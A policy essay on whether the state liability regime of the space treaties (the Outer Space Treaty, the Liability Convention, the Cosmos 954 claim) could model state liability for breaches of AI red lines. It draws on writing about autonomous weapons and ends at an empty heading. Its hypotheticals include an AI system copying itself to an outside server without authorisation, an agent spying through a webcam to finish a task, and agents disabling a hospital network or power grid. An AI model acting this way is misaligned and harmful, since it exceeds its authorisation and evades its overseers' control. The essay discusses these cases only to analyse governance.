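# State liability for private space activities as a model for breaches of AI red lines

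## What the space treaties require and what an AI red line is

International space law is one of the few areas in which states have promised to pay for harm that private companies cause, such as damage from a falling rocket, without requiring the victim to prove that anyone was careless. The question is whether states should make the same promise for cases in which their companies' artificial intelligence (AI) systems do something that states have agreed to forbid.

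The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires the state behind a launch to pay for damage the launched object does on the ground. At the start of 2025, the first treaty had 116 parties and the second had 100, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS).

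AI has no counterpart to these treaties. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same week he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI, and said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because their makers had to answer for them. Under space law, by contrast, the victim's government claims against another government, which may then bill the company under its own law.

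There are broadly three views on what AI policy should take from the space rule. The first is that states should be liable without proof of fault, as they are under the space rule. The second is that states should owe only due diligence, meaning reasonable measures to prevent harm, while developers should be liable without proof of fault. The third is that payment after the event is the wrong tool for the worst cases, and that states should put their effort into prevention and verification. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the space rule has worked in practice, and there is little evidence of that. Most of it comes from one claim, over the Soviet government satellite Cosmos 954, which came down in Canada in 1978. The claim ended in a negotiated payment.

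### Responsibility: Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty's full name begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Its Article VI has three sentences.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether carried out by governmental agencies or non-governmental entities, and for assuring that those activities conform to the Treaty. Under ordinary international law, a state is responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its control, but not normally for what a private company does on its own account. Frans von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), calls the Treaty's level of direct and full state responsibility unique.

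Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, describes this departure as a compromise between the United States, which wanted private entities to use space freely, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity there altogether. They agreed to allow private activity as long as a state was responsible for it. According to von der Dunk, they also assumed that only states would have the technology to operate in space, so government engineers could keep less expert companies under control. But large private operators, above all in the United States, now hire so many of the best people that von der Dunk questions whether the authorities can still judge who is fit to fly.

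Under the second sentence of Article VI, the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". In practice this has meant licensing. A growing number of countries have space laws, and von der Dunk writes that all of these include some form of authorisation, such as a licence, permit or approval, with conditions on the safe use of technology. Because supervision must be "continuing", the duty extends past the day of the launch, and a government that only issues a licence has not fully met it.

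The last sentence provides that when an international organisation carries on activities in space, both the organisation and the participating states that are parties to the Treaty are responsible for compliance. Governments therefore cannot avoid their obligations by acting through a joint body.

The Treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State". Pedrazzi thinks these terms probably cover both the state from whose territory a company operates and the state whose nationality it has, so two or more states may be responsible for one private activity. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for every private breach or only for its own failure to authorise and supervise.

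Responsibility is a general notion, much older than space law. In *Responsibility in Space Law*, a set of short statements from the International Institute of Space Law, Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar explain it as what follows when a state breaks an obligation. The state then has new obligations, chiefly to repair the harm, which it can do with money or with something as immaterial as an apology. So responsibility under Article VI requires a breach, meaning that someone did what the Treaty or another rule of international law forbids, or failed to do what it requires.

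Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty is a good example because it is itself a kind of red line. States undertake not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Suppose a private company put such a weapon into orbit and it hurt nobody. On the prevailing reading of Article VI, the company's act would count as its state's act, and the state would have broken the Treaty. Other states could demand that it put the matter right, but they would have no damage to claim for.

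### Liability: Article VII and the launching state

Liability is a duty to pay for damage, and it can exist where no one has broken any rule. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state "internationally liable" for damage caused by a space object if the state launched the object, procured its launch, or provided the territory or facility for the launch. This covers damage to another party to the Treaty, or to that party's people and companies, whether on Earth, in the air or in space.

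Article VII is short and leaves much unsettled. Pedrazzi points out that it does not explicitly require fault, or even a wrongful act, and does not indicate whether the state has any defence. It also states no link to Article VI. The separation goes back to the UN's 1963 declaration of principles for space, which put responsibility for national activities in paragraph 5 and liability for launches in paragraph 8, according to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*. On the day it adopted the declaration, the General Assembly asked COPUOS to prepare a separate convention on liability. According to UNOOSA, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, negotiations in the committee's legal subcommittee lasted until 1972. The Liability Convention, which elaborates on Article VII, came into force that September.

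Absolute liability comes from Article II of the Liability Convention, and it falls on the launching state, whoever owns the space object. People often write instead that Article VI makes states absolutely liable for what their companies do in space, but the words "fault", "damage" and "compensation" appear nowhere in that article. *Passing the Buck to Rogers* (Von der Dunk, 2007) attributes part of the confusion to the intricate relationship between liability and responsibility, and part to the different meanings of "liability" in different bodies of law.

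The sale of a satellite can transfer the duty to supervise it under Article VI without transferring liability for the damage it causes. Suppose a company in state A buys a place for its satellite on a rocket launched from state B. The company later sells the satellite to a buyer in state C, and the satellite then falls on a town in state D. State B is a launching state because the launch took place from its territory. State A is also one if the company's purchase counts as procurement by A, which the text leaves unclear. State C took no part in the launch, so under the wording it is not a launching state, even though its company owns the satellite and C has probably had a duty to supervise it since the sale.

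The two rules connect in one case, when a company launches from a ship on the high seas, outside any state's territory. Some authors, reading the Liability Convention literally, have concluded that it would not cover such a launch. Pedrazzi reports that the prevailing interpretation uses Article VI to bring the launch under the Convention. If private activities count as the activities of the national state, that state is the one "which launches".

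Lawyers also disagree about whether liability requires a wrongful act. *Space Liability* (Bratu, Makapela and colleagues), another collection from the International Institute of Space Law, includes two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Gabriele Redigonda writes that absolute liability requires only proof that the event caused the damage, while Stephan Hobe calls liability the consequence of an unlawful act. Pedrazzi sides with Redigonda, holding that the liability exists whether or not the conduct was wrongful, but grants that opinion is far from unanimous.

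The text of the Convention supports Pedrazzi's view. Its preamble states that space objects may on occasion cause damage despite precautions, and a later article treats unlawful activities more harshly, which would be odd if every case of liability already involved an unlawful act. General international law also allows for a duty to compensate for lawful acts. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, explained in the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility that states may owe compensation for something they were entitled to do, and that the breach would lie in failing to pay it. A state whose rocket stage lands on a foreign farmhouse may have done nothing unlawful, but it still owes the farmer's government compensation and breaches international law if it refuses to pay.

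Launching rockets is permitted and even encouraged, and the Convention in effect makes launching states pay for accidents. An AI red line, by contrast, marks something that nobody is supposed to do at all.

### The Liability Convention, step by step

Article I of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) defines "damage" as loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property belonging to states, people, companies or intergovernmental organisations. These are all fairly tangible harms, and Pedrazzi concludes that the drafters chiefly had in mind the physical effects of an impact, or possibly contamination after one.

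A launching state is a state that launches a space object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. A single launch can therefore have several launching states. Attempted launches count, so the Convention covers a rocket that explodes on its way up. The term "space object" includes component parts and the launch vehicle, and most commentators think it also includes debris from dead satellites.

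Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" to pay compensation for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. This rule has drawn attention to space law as a model. The claimant must show the damage, the object that caused it and the state that launched the object, but need not show why the object came down. Von der Dunk gives two reasons for this strict standard. Victims on the ground and their governments might lack the technology to find out what had gone wrong on board, and a claim that depended on fault could then fail for lack of evidence. The drafters also regarded spaceflight as close to an ultra-hazardous activity, in which even the most advanced states were working at the limits of their ability. Both reasons have clear parallels in AI, where outsiders usually cannot inspect the system that harmed them.

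Article II applies whatever caused the damage, so it already covers some accidents that involve AI. If an AI system on board steered a satellite into a city, the launching state would owe compensation, just as it would if a broken valve had caused the crash. But Bratu and colleagues ask whether the existing provisions can handle space objects that act without human control, and von der Dunk suspects that simple concepts such as "launching State" may stop working once machines make the decisions.

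A different standard applies to damage in space. Under Article III, if one state's space object damages another's anywhere other than on the surface of the Earth, the launching state is liable only if the damage is due to its fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible. Von der Dunk considers this milder rule justified because the parties are equals, both having chosen to be in orbit and both having the technology to protect themselves. The rule is also much harder to apply, because the Convention does not define fault and no binding standard sets out what a careful satellite operator does. Redigonda, in the collection by Bratu and colleagues, suggests that courts and arbitrators could measure an operator's conduct against voluntary norms such as the 2019 COPUOS guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Fault-based liability for AI would face the same difficulty,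 since somebody would first have to settle what a careful developer does.

Articles IV and V cover accidents that involve more than one launching state. Both make the liable states jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the states then divide it among themselves. Article V applies this rule to states that launch together, and it treats the state that provided the territory or facility as a participant. The participants may agree in advance on how to divide the compensation, but their agreement does not bind the victim.

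Under Article IV, if objects from two states collide in space and the wreckage injures a third state, the first two are jointly and severally liable to the third. Their liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft, but depends on fault for damage to the third state's own space object. If the wreckage does 90 million dollars' worth of damage to a port, for example, the third state may demand the full amount from either launching state without showing which was to blame. The two launching states then divide the cost according to their fault, say 60 million and 30 million, or pay 45 million each if nobody can establish how much each was at fault.

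The defence in Article VI of the Convention (not Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty) is narrow. A launching state escapes absolute liability only to the extent that it proves that the claimant state, or people whom that state represents, were grossly negligent or intended to cause damage. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not a defence, and the article contains no exception for storms or for sabotage by outsiders. If hackers in one country took control of another country's satellite and brought it down on a third, the launching state would still have to pay, on the wording of the text. Strict liability in other bodies of law also requires no proof of fault, but most such rules allow more defences, so "absolute" is the better word here.

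The launching state loses even the narrow defence if its activities that caused the damage violated international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. In the earlier example, a state responsible for a nuclear weapon in orbit would lose the defence if the weapon fell and caused damage. This is the only place where the Convention combines a broken prohibition with a duty to pay, which makes it the nearest thing in space law to liability for crossing a red line. The effect is modest because the state could seldom have used the defence anyway, and the violation does not increase the compensation it owes.

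Under Article VII of the Convention, nationals of the launching state have no claim and have to rely on that state's domestic law. The article also excludes foreigners while they are taking part in the operation of the space object, or while they are close to a planned launch or recovery site at the launching state's invitation.

The remaining rules concern the claim itself.

| Stage | What the Convention provides | Articles |
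|---|---|---|
| Who may claim | A state, for its own damage or for its nationals; if the state of nationality does not claim, the state where the damage happened; after that, the victim's state of permanent residence | VIII |
| Channel | Diplomatic channels; a state without diplomatic relations may ask another state to act for it, or go through the UN Secretary-General if both sides are UN members | IX |
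| Time limit | One year from the damage or from the identification of the launching state, with more time for a claimant that could not reasonably have known; the claimant may revise the claim until one year after the full extent of the damage is known | X |
| Domestic courts | No need to try them first, but no claim under the Convention while a claim for the same damage is before the launching state's courts | XI |
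| Amount | Whatever restores the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage | XII |
| Deadlock | After a year of failed negotiations, either state may require a claims commission, normally of three members | XIV–XVII |
| Outcome | The commission decides the merits and the sum; its award binds only if both states agreed to that, and is otherwise a recommendation to consider in good faith | XVIII–XIX |
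| Costs | The two states share the commission's expenses equally unless it decides otherwise | XX |

Some of these rules favour victims. In ordinary diplomatic protection, a government can usually take up an injured citizen's claim only after the citizen has tried the foreign courts. The Convention drops that condition. It also sets no ceiling on compensation, and Hobe, in the collection by Bratu and colleagues, describes the liability as in principle unlimited.

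Other rules leave the victim dependent on governments. If a rocket stage destroys a farmer's house, the farmer cannot bring a claim under the Convention. The farmer can sue in the launching state's courts, if those courts will hear the case, or hope that a government takes up the matter. A government may decline, for instance because it wants something else from the launching state.

The procedure is also slow. A claimant may take a year to file, and the two states then have a year to negotiate. If they fail, they may need up to six months to appoint the commission, which has a year to decide. An award can therefore come about three and a half years after the damage, or later if the commission extends its deadline.

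The commission's award binds the launching state only if the two states agreed in advance that it would be final and binding. Otherwise, the commission issues a reasoned, public recommendation, which the launching state must only consider in good faith. The commission can start work without the launching state's cooperation, because if one side fails to appoint its member, the other can ask the chairman to sit alone. Pedrazzi regards the liability rules as the Convention's strength and the settlement of claims as its main flaw. It is hard to disagree, since the Convention makes it easy to establish that a state owes money but provides no way to make it pay.

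Von der Dunk notes that a private firm has no liability at the international level, whatever part it played in building, owning or operating the space object. States have therefore had a strong reason to require firms to reimburse them under national law, and almost all national space laws address liability. In the United States, for instance, a licensed operator must carry insurance or otherwise cover third-party claims up to certain limits. The financial pressure on a company thus comes from its own government, and the terms of the licence determine how strong it is.

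### Red lines and crossings

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on a use of AI or a behaviour of an AI system, meant to hold regardless of the benefits of breaking it. Scientists, former heads of state and others launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, and it defines the term similarly. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats.

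Most writing on AI red lines distinguishes between uses and behaviours. A red line on use binds people. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. The ban would apply even if the system were perfectly capable of the task, because the wrong lies in giving it the task.

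A red line on behaviour limits what an AI system itself does, whether or not anyone asked for it. The usual example is self-replication, in which the system copies itself without human authorisation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, treats such lines as design constraints. The developer must build the system so that it will not cross the line even if a user explicitly tells it to, and must show this before release.

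The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) uses surveillance to show that the same subject can involve both limits on use and limits on behaviour. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI to analyse video footage, which is a limit on use. An AI agent that spied on someone through a webcam because this helped it finish a legitimate task would break a limit on behaviour, even if its user had never thought of surveillance. The article predicts that governments will enforce limits on use mainly through penalties after a breach, as they do with other rules on human conduct, and limits on behaviour partly through design requirements set beforehand.

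The distinction matters for state responsibility. Only a government can hand over its nuclear launch authority, and if it did so in breach of an obligation, it would be responsible under ordinary international law. Self-replication is far more likely to happen on a private company's servers. Under the ordinary rules, the company's state would not be responsible for the replication itself, though it might be responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions. A rule modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would mainly matter in cases like this, where the conduct is that of a company under the state's jurisdiction rather than the state itself.

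A crossing is an event in which a red line is broken, whether or not anyone is harmed. If an AI system under test copies itself to an outside server, and engineers find and delete the copy within the hour, a crossing has occurred but has caused no damage. A state could be responsible for it if a treaty obliged states to ensure that no such thing happened, but the state would owe no compensation under a rule like Article II of the Liability Convention. If an AI system with a plain software fault instead shuts down a foreign port for a week, the damage does not come from a crossing, because nobody has agreed to forbid software faults. A rule that copied Article II, with a definition of damage wide enough to include lost trade, would make the state pay for the port's closure too, and so would go well beyond enforcing red lines.

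A state can be responsible only for breaking an obligation it has, and most of the obligations needed for AI do not exist yet. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring, but it creates no obligations between other countries. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance has the support of all 193 member states but is not a treaty. At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document was a call for investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

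If states do write red lines into a treaty, much will depend on the wording. The World Economic Forum article says a red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid obviously unacceptable behaviour, and apply in the same way everywhere. It acknowledges that several popular candidates do not meet these criteria. Whether an AI system has given advice on weapons of mass destruction, for example, depends partly on what the user intended and already knew. The essay on the OECD's website compares self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which could describe a system that asks for more computing power to finish an ordinary job. It proposes marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area case by case.

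Vague wording would weaken an AI liability rule more than it would the space rule. A claimant under Article II of the Liability Convention never has to show that anyone broke a rule. A piece of a satellite found in a field, with a serial number on it, can provide most of the evidence needed. If states agreed to pay only for damage that resulted from crossing a red line, the claimant would also have to prove that the line was crossed, probably with logs and test results that only the developer holds. Absolute liability was meant to spare the victims of falling rockets a similar difficulty.

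## The case for making states answer without proof of fault

The fullest argument for making states pay without proof of fault also begins with the difficulty of proof, but it concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human direction. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) asks who should answer when such a weapon sinks a cruise ship or kills everyone in a village without anyone intending it. A case for a similar rule on civilian AI can draw on her argument, on later proposals about autonomous weapons and on space law. These parts fit together fairly well. The main gap is that the writers on weapons mostly assume that the state that pays is the one that chose to use the system.

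### When nobody can show who was at fault

Under international criminal law, a person commits a war crime only by acting wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. If an autonomous vessel mistakes a liner for a warship, perhaps nobody has acted wilfully. Some scholars would therefore extend the definition of war crimes to include negligence. Crootof rejects this, because lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a criminal. She also thinks it unjust to convict a person for something a machine did independently and unpredictably.

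Crootof proposes holding the state responsible instead. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and she defines a "war tort" as a serious violation of the law of war that makes a state responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. For autonomous weapons, she wants this responsibility to be strict, meaning that it applies without proof of fault. To prove fault, a claimant would have to show that somebody was careless in designing, making, programming or using the weapon, and that this carelessness caused the harm. Crootof considers that nearly impossible when even the weapon's makers cannot predict its behaviour. Under strict liability, the state in effect answers for everyone who worked on the weapon, and the victim does not have to find out which of them made the mistake.

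This part of the argument applies to civilian AI with little change. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network and disables it. One company trained the model, a second adapted it, and a third gave it the task. Each can plausibly blame the other two, and the hospital's lawyers have no access to the records that would show who was at fault. If a state had to answer for all three companies, the hospital's government would only need to show what the system did and which state was answerable for it.

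Crootof's war torts are also closer to red lines than anything in the Liability Convention, because a war tort is by definition a breach of a serious prohibition, while Article II of the Convention covers accidents in a lawful activity. A claimant would have to prove the breach, but not that anyone was to blame for it. However, the wording of some prohibitions could still make blame relevant. The law of war forbids attacks whose *expected* harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a claimant may have to argue about what an attacker should have expected. A red line against "attempting to deceive" would raise a similar problem, but one against self-replication without authorisation would largely avoid it because it describes an event.

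Crootof's argument is in tension with the idea of a red line, however. She turns to tort law partly because she thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to ban, and she quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". A state that pays for its accidents may carry on with the activity, but no payment is supposed to make it acceptable to cross a red line. Supporters of liability can reply that the price applies to lawful activity near the line, such as building and running very capable systems, and that the prohibition stays in place. That is a good answer for accidental crossings but a much weaker one for deliberate crossings, since a government that wanted to cross the line could budget for the compensation.

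### How carefully, and how often

Crootof argues that strict liability would make states consider how often they use a dangerous system as well as how carefully they use it. She takes this point from the economic analysis of accident law, citing Steven Shavell's 1980 comparison of strict liability with negligence.

Let *x* be the cost of precautions each time someone uses the system, and let *L(x)* be the expected harm that remains after those precautions, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. The full cost of each use is then *x + L(x)*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimizes this sum.

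Under a fault-based rule, an operator that spends *x\** has met its legal duty and pays nothing if an accident happens, so it will use the system whenever the benefit is greater than *x\**. Under strict liability, the operator pays for every accident. It still spends *x\**, because that minimizes its total cost, but it uses the system only when the benefit is greater than *x\* + L(x\*)*.

Suppose a navy spends 2 million dollars on precautions for each patrol by an autonomous boat. The precautions leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost others 5 billion dollars, so the expected harm is 5 million dollars per patrol. Under a fault-based rule, the navy will send the boat on a patrol worth 3 million dollars, because it pays only the 2 million for precautions. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 7 million dollars in total, so it will not send the boat.

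The calculation assumes that the operator can pay. A company that would go bankrupt after one billion dollars of damage has little financial reason to worry about causing five billion. States have far more money, as Crootof points out, and this is one of the best reasons for making them liable for the largest AI accidents.

It also assumes that whoever pays also decides how often to use the system. This is roughly true of a government weapon. If a private firm owned the boat and the state paid for its accidents, the firm's own cost would still be 2 million dollars, so it would still send the boat out. To change the firm's decision, the government would have to limit the number of boats it licensed or pass the remaining cost on to the firm, for instance through compulsory insurance or a right to reclaim the money. Governments do something similar for rocket launches. But the effect of state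 liability on a private AI developer would depend on national law, and an international rule that only made states pay could leave the developer's incentives almost unchanged.

Crootof also expects strict liability to give states a reason to protect their weapons against hacking, or to deploy fewer of them. A government that had to pay for damage a stolen AI model caused abroad would have a similar reason to insist that developers secure their models.

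Crootof's case for strict liability rests on two features of autonomous weapons: they act independently, and their makers intend them to kill. She thinks a negligence standard may be more appropriate for weapons that lack either feature. Civilian AI systems can be just as unpredictable, but they are not built to kill. Supporters of strict liability would therefore have to show that some civilian systems are ultra-hazardous, which in law means that they carry a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot remove. This is plausible for a model that could help design a pathogen or attack a power grid, but not for AI in general. Red lines would help keep the rule narrow, because states could attach liability to a short list of forbidden events without classifying all AI as ultra-hazardous.

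### Paying without accepting blame

Governments might refuse a duty to pay without proof of fault. Crootof replies that states often object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. Her main example is Iran Air Flight 655.

In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system was running in a semi-autonomous mode and labelled the plane an F-14 fighter. The crew authorised the system to fire, despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. The United States offered to compensate the families soon afterwards. When Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 it agreed to pay the families 61.8 million dollars, but it never admitted fault.

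Crootof also mentions smaller, more routine payments. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about 32 million dollars to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq. NATO's agreement on forces stationed abroad gives people in the host country a way to claim damages for harm done by visiting troops. She infers from all these examples that states might accept a formal duty to pay for war torts, or at least for those caused by autonomous weapons.

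The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A government that pays voluntarily decides whether to pay, whom to pay and how much, and a strict liability treaty would take away that control. The Iran Air settlement took eight years and followed a dispute over jurisdiction. The NATO agreement is better evidence because it is binding, but it is between allies who want the troops there. All the examples concern a government's own forces. When a private company causes the harm, its government has less blame to fear, which should make payment easier to accept, but taxpayers may object to paying for a company's accident.

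### Treaties that states could copy

Crootof is less definite about what legal form her proposal should take. In the section "Forms and Forums", she suggests a broad framework treaty on autonomous weapons, with a separate protocol on liability. The treaties she cites as precedents mainly require governments to pass national laws. The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for suspected war criminals and either try or extradite them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to adopt national measures to implement it. Neither is a precedent for making states pay without proof of fault. She cites no space treaty there, although the Liability Convention would have supported her proposal better.

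Some of her ideas would improve on the Liability Convention. She doubts that the International Court of Justice would be much use, because only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction when she wrote and four of the five permanent members of the Security Council did not. She proposes a special tribunal and independent "International Representative Plaintiffs", who could sue a state on behalf of the people it had harmed. A victim whose own government declined to bring a claim could petition one of these plaintiffs.

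Elizabeth Fuzaylova used Crootof's term in a 2019 *Cardozo Law Review* article whose subtitle calls for "a limited strict liability tort regime". Crootof uses the same phrase for a regime confined to autonomous weapons. Jason Lee, in *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability*, cites Fuzaylova on the obstacle of sovereign immunity, which generally prevents people from suing a state in another country's courts. A treaty claim by one government against another would avoid that obstacle. But the obstacle is smaller for civilian AI because a private developer has no sovereign immunity, so its victims can sue it if they can find a court with jurisdiction and prove their case. This removes one of the strongest reasons for turning to the state.

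Lee's own 2024 proposal calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons that would adapt several articles of the Outer Space Treaty, including Article IV on weapons of mass destruction, Article VI on responsibility and Article VII on liability. The adapted Article VI would make states responsible for private companies that develop or deploy autonomous weapons. The adapted Article VII would cover accidents, including those caused by flaws in machine learning. Lee expects this liability to push governments towards systems and rules of engagement that are less likely to lead to violations of the law of war.

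Of the proposals about weapons, Lee's comes closest to a rule for private AI because it includes companies from the start, but it gives little detail on how the rule would work. Lee expects a clause like Article VII to let victims sue the military, whereas under the Liability Convention states bring the claims. Lee also describes that Convention as active since 2021, but it has been in force since 1972. More seriously, the proposal does not identify an act to take the place of a launch. For a weapon, the act could be a government's decision to field it. A civilian model may be trained in one country, hosted in a second and used in a third, and no single event corresponds to a launch.

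Copying Article VI carries another risk, which Massingham and Stephens describe for commercial spacecraft in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*. Ordinarily, a state answers for a private group's use of force only if the state had "effective control" of what the group did. Article VI appears to set a much lower threshold. If a company's autonomous satellite malfunctioned and destroyed another country's satellite, a literal reading of Article VI could make the malfunction a use of force by the company's state, and could even draw that state into an armed conflict it knew nothing about. Massingham and Stephens see some room to exclude mistakes, but they find no state practice showing how governments would treat such a case.

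The same could happen if a private AI agent shut down a foreign power grid. A treaty that treated the company's act as the state's act, in order to secure compensation, might also give the victim an argument for retaliating. Its drafters could prevent this by specifying that the attribution applies only to repairing the harm and stopping the breach, not to the law governing the use of force. A rule copied word for word from space law would lack that safeguard.

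### What governments have agreed about autonomous weapons

Governments have already agreed on a principle that seems to support this view. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

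Under the principle, a government or a commander cannot reject a complaint on the ground that the machine made the decision. But the principle does not settle whether they are responsible only for carelessness or for every accident. A system that punished reckless commanders would satisfy it, and so would fault-based liability or absolute liability. Another of the eleven principles leaves the details of accountability to applicable international law, so the existing standards do not change. This was probably necessary for agreement, because the parties work by consensus and some of them wanted no new law. The principles are also not binding, and they concern weapons.

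Since then, governments have made some progress on defining the weapons. In September 2026, an expert group adopted a consensus report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this wording could cover components that are not weapons but may supply information for an attack. A private company's image-analysis software might therefore count as part of a weapon. Even then, the state using the weapon would be the obvious one to hold responsible.

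The CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text shrank during the last night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three in the morning. The mandate leaves the instrument's contents open enough to allow a liability clause,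 but a single government could block one.

### Is absolute liability already a general principle?

The view would be much stronger if states already had to pay for damage from all very dangerous activities, because then it might not need a new treaty. Canada argued in 1979 that they did, in its claim over Cosmos 954, which is included in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada relied mainly on the Liability Convention, but added that absolute liability applies to all high-risk activities. It noted that numerous international agreements repeat this principle, and concluded that it was a general principle of law, binding states even without a treaty.

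The case for liability without fault has some support in national law, since many legal systems impose it for unusually dangerous activities. Crootof cites the English decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) and a similar rule in American tort law. If advanced AI belongs among these activities, a court might extend the principle to it.

But national rules of this kind generally place liability on whoever runs the activity. They support a claim against an AI company, or against a government that operates its own system, but they do not show that a government must pay for harm caused by a private company. International agreements on nuclear accidents have the same limitation. The 1963 Vienna Convention, for instance, makes the operator of the nuclear installation absolutely liable. The International Law Commission also chose operator liability when it later drafted principles on losses from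 hazardous activities.

Other treaties are also poor evidence that states have generally accepted liability without fault as a principle. Crootof quotes the legal scholar Noah Sachs, who found in 2008 that states had negotiated more than a dozen civil liability treaties on cross-border environmental damage, but that few had entered into force. If states thought they were already liable without fault, one would expect them to be less reluctant to ratify treaties that made this explicit.

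Canada's own case did not settle the question either. The Soviet Union agreed to pay, but the 1981 settlement does not address the principle or liability under the Convention. Canada was also arguing as a claimant, over a satellite that belonged to the Soviet government. Its statement is useful to anyone drafting an AI treaty because it shows that at least one state was prepared to defend a broad rule of absolute liability. But it is weak evidence that states already owe compensation for what private AI systems do.

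### AI errors as force majeure

Even if states wrote red lines into a treaty and accepted responsibility when private actors crossed them, a government could still claim that an AI error was force majeure. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, this defence excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. The state cannot use the defence if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it had assumed the risk.

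Fatemah Albader, of Kuwait International Law School, applies each of these conditions to autonomous weapons and concludes that the defence should always fail. She argues that a malfunction is foreseeable because it has happened before, as in 2007, when a semi-autonomous weapon of the South African armed forces malfunctioned, killing and wounding several soldiers. She considers hacking foreseeable too. She also argues that the weapon's behaviour is not beyond the state's control in the relevant sense, because the state chose to deploy it. Albader accepts that a state might sometimes be unable to stop a hijacked weapon, which could satisfy the condition of material impossibility. For such cases she relies on assumption of risk, arguing that a state that deploys a weapon knowing it may go wrong has accepted the consequences, just as launching states have under Article II of the Liability Convention.

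Albader probably stretches assumption of risk too far. She reports that the International Law Commission accepted that force majeure might cover bombs accidentally released from a military aircraft in unavoidable distress. Every air force knows that its aircraft may get into distress, so if using risky equipment were always enough to assume the risk, the defence could not apply in that case. A tribunal might therefore accept force majeure for a rare AI failure that happened despite good safeguards.

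An AI treaty that imposed absolute liability, as Article II of the Liability Convention does, would make it irrelevant whether anyone could have predicted the system's behaviour. Force majeure removes the wrongfulness of a breach, but liability under Article II does not depend on a breach. If the treaty required payment only when a red line was crossed, its drafters would need to state that force majeure does not affect the payment, since a crossing is a breach and governments would otherwise try to excuse it.

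This matters more for civilian AI than for weapons. Albader's argument covers only conduct that international law already attributes to a state, and it depends on the state's choice to deploy the weapon. A government facing a claim over a private company's model could often truthfully say that it had not deployed the model, had no warning of the failure and could not have stopped it. Absolute liability would make it pay anyway. Crootof and Albader can justify that result for weapons by the state's decision to field them. For a private system, the justification would have to be that the government allowed the company to operate, had the power to supervise it, and shared in the benefits while people abroad bore part of the risk.

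## The case for a duty of care on states and strict liability on developers

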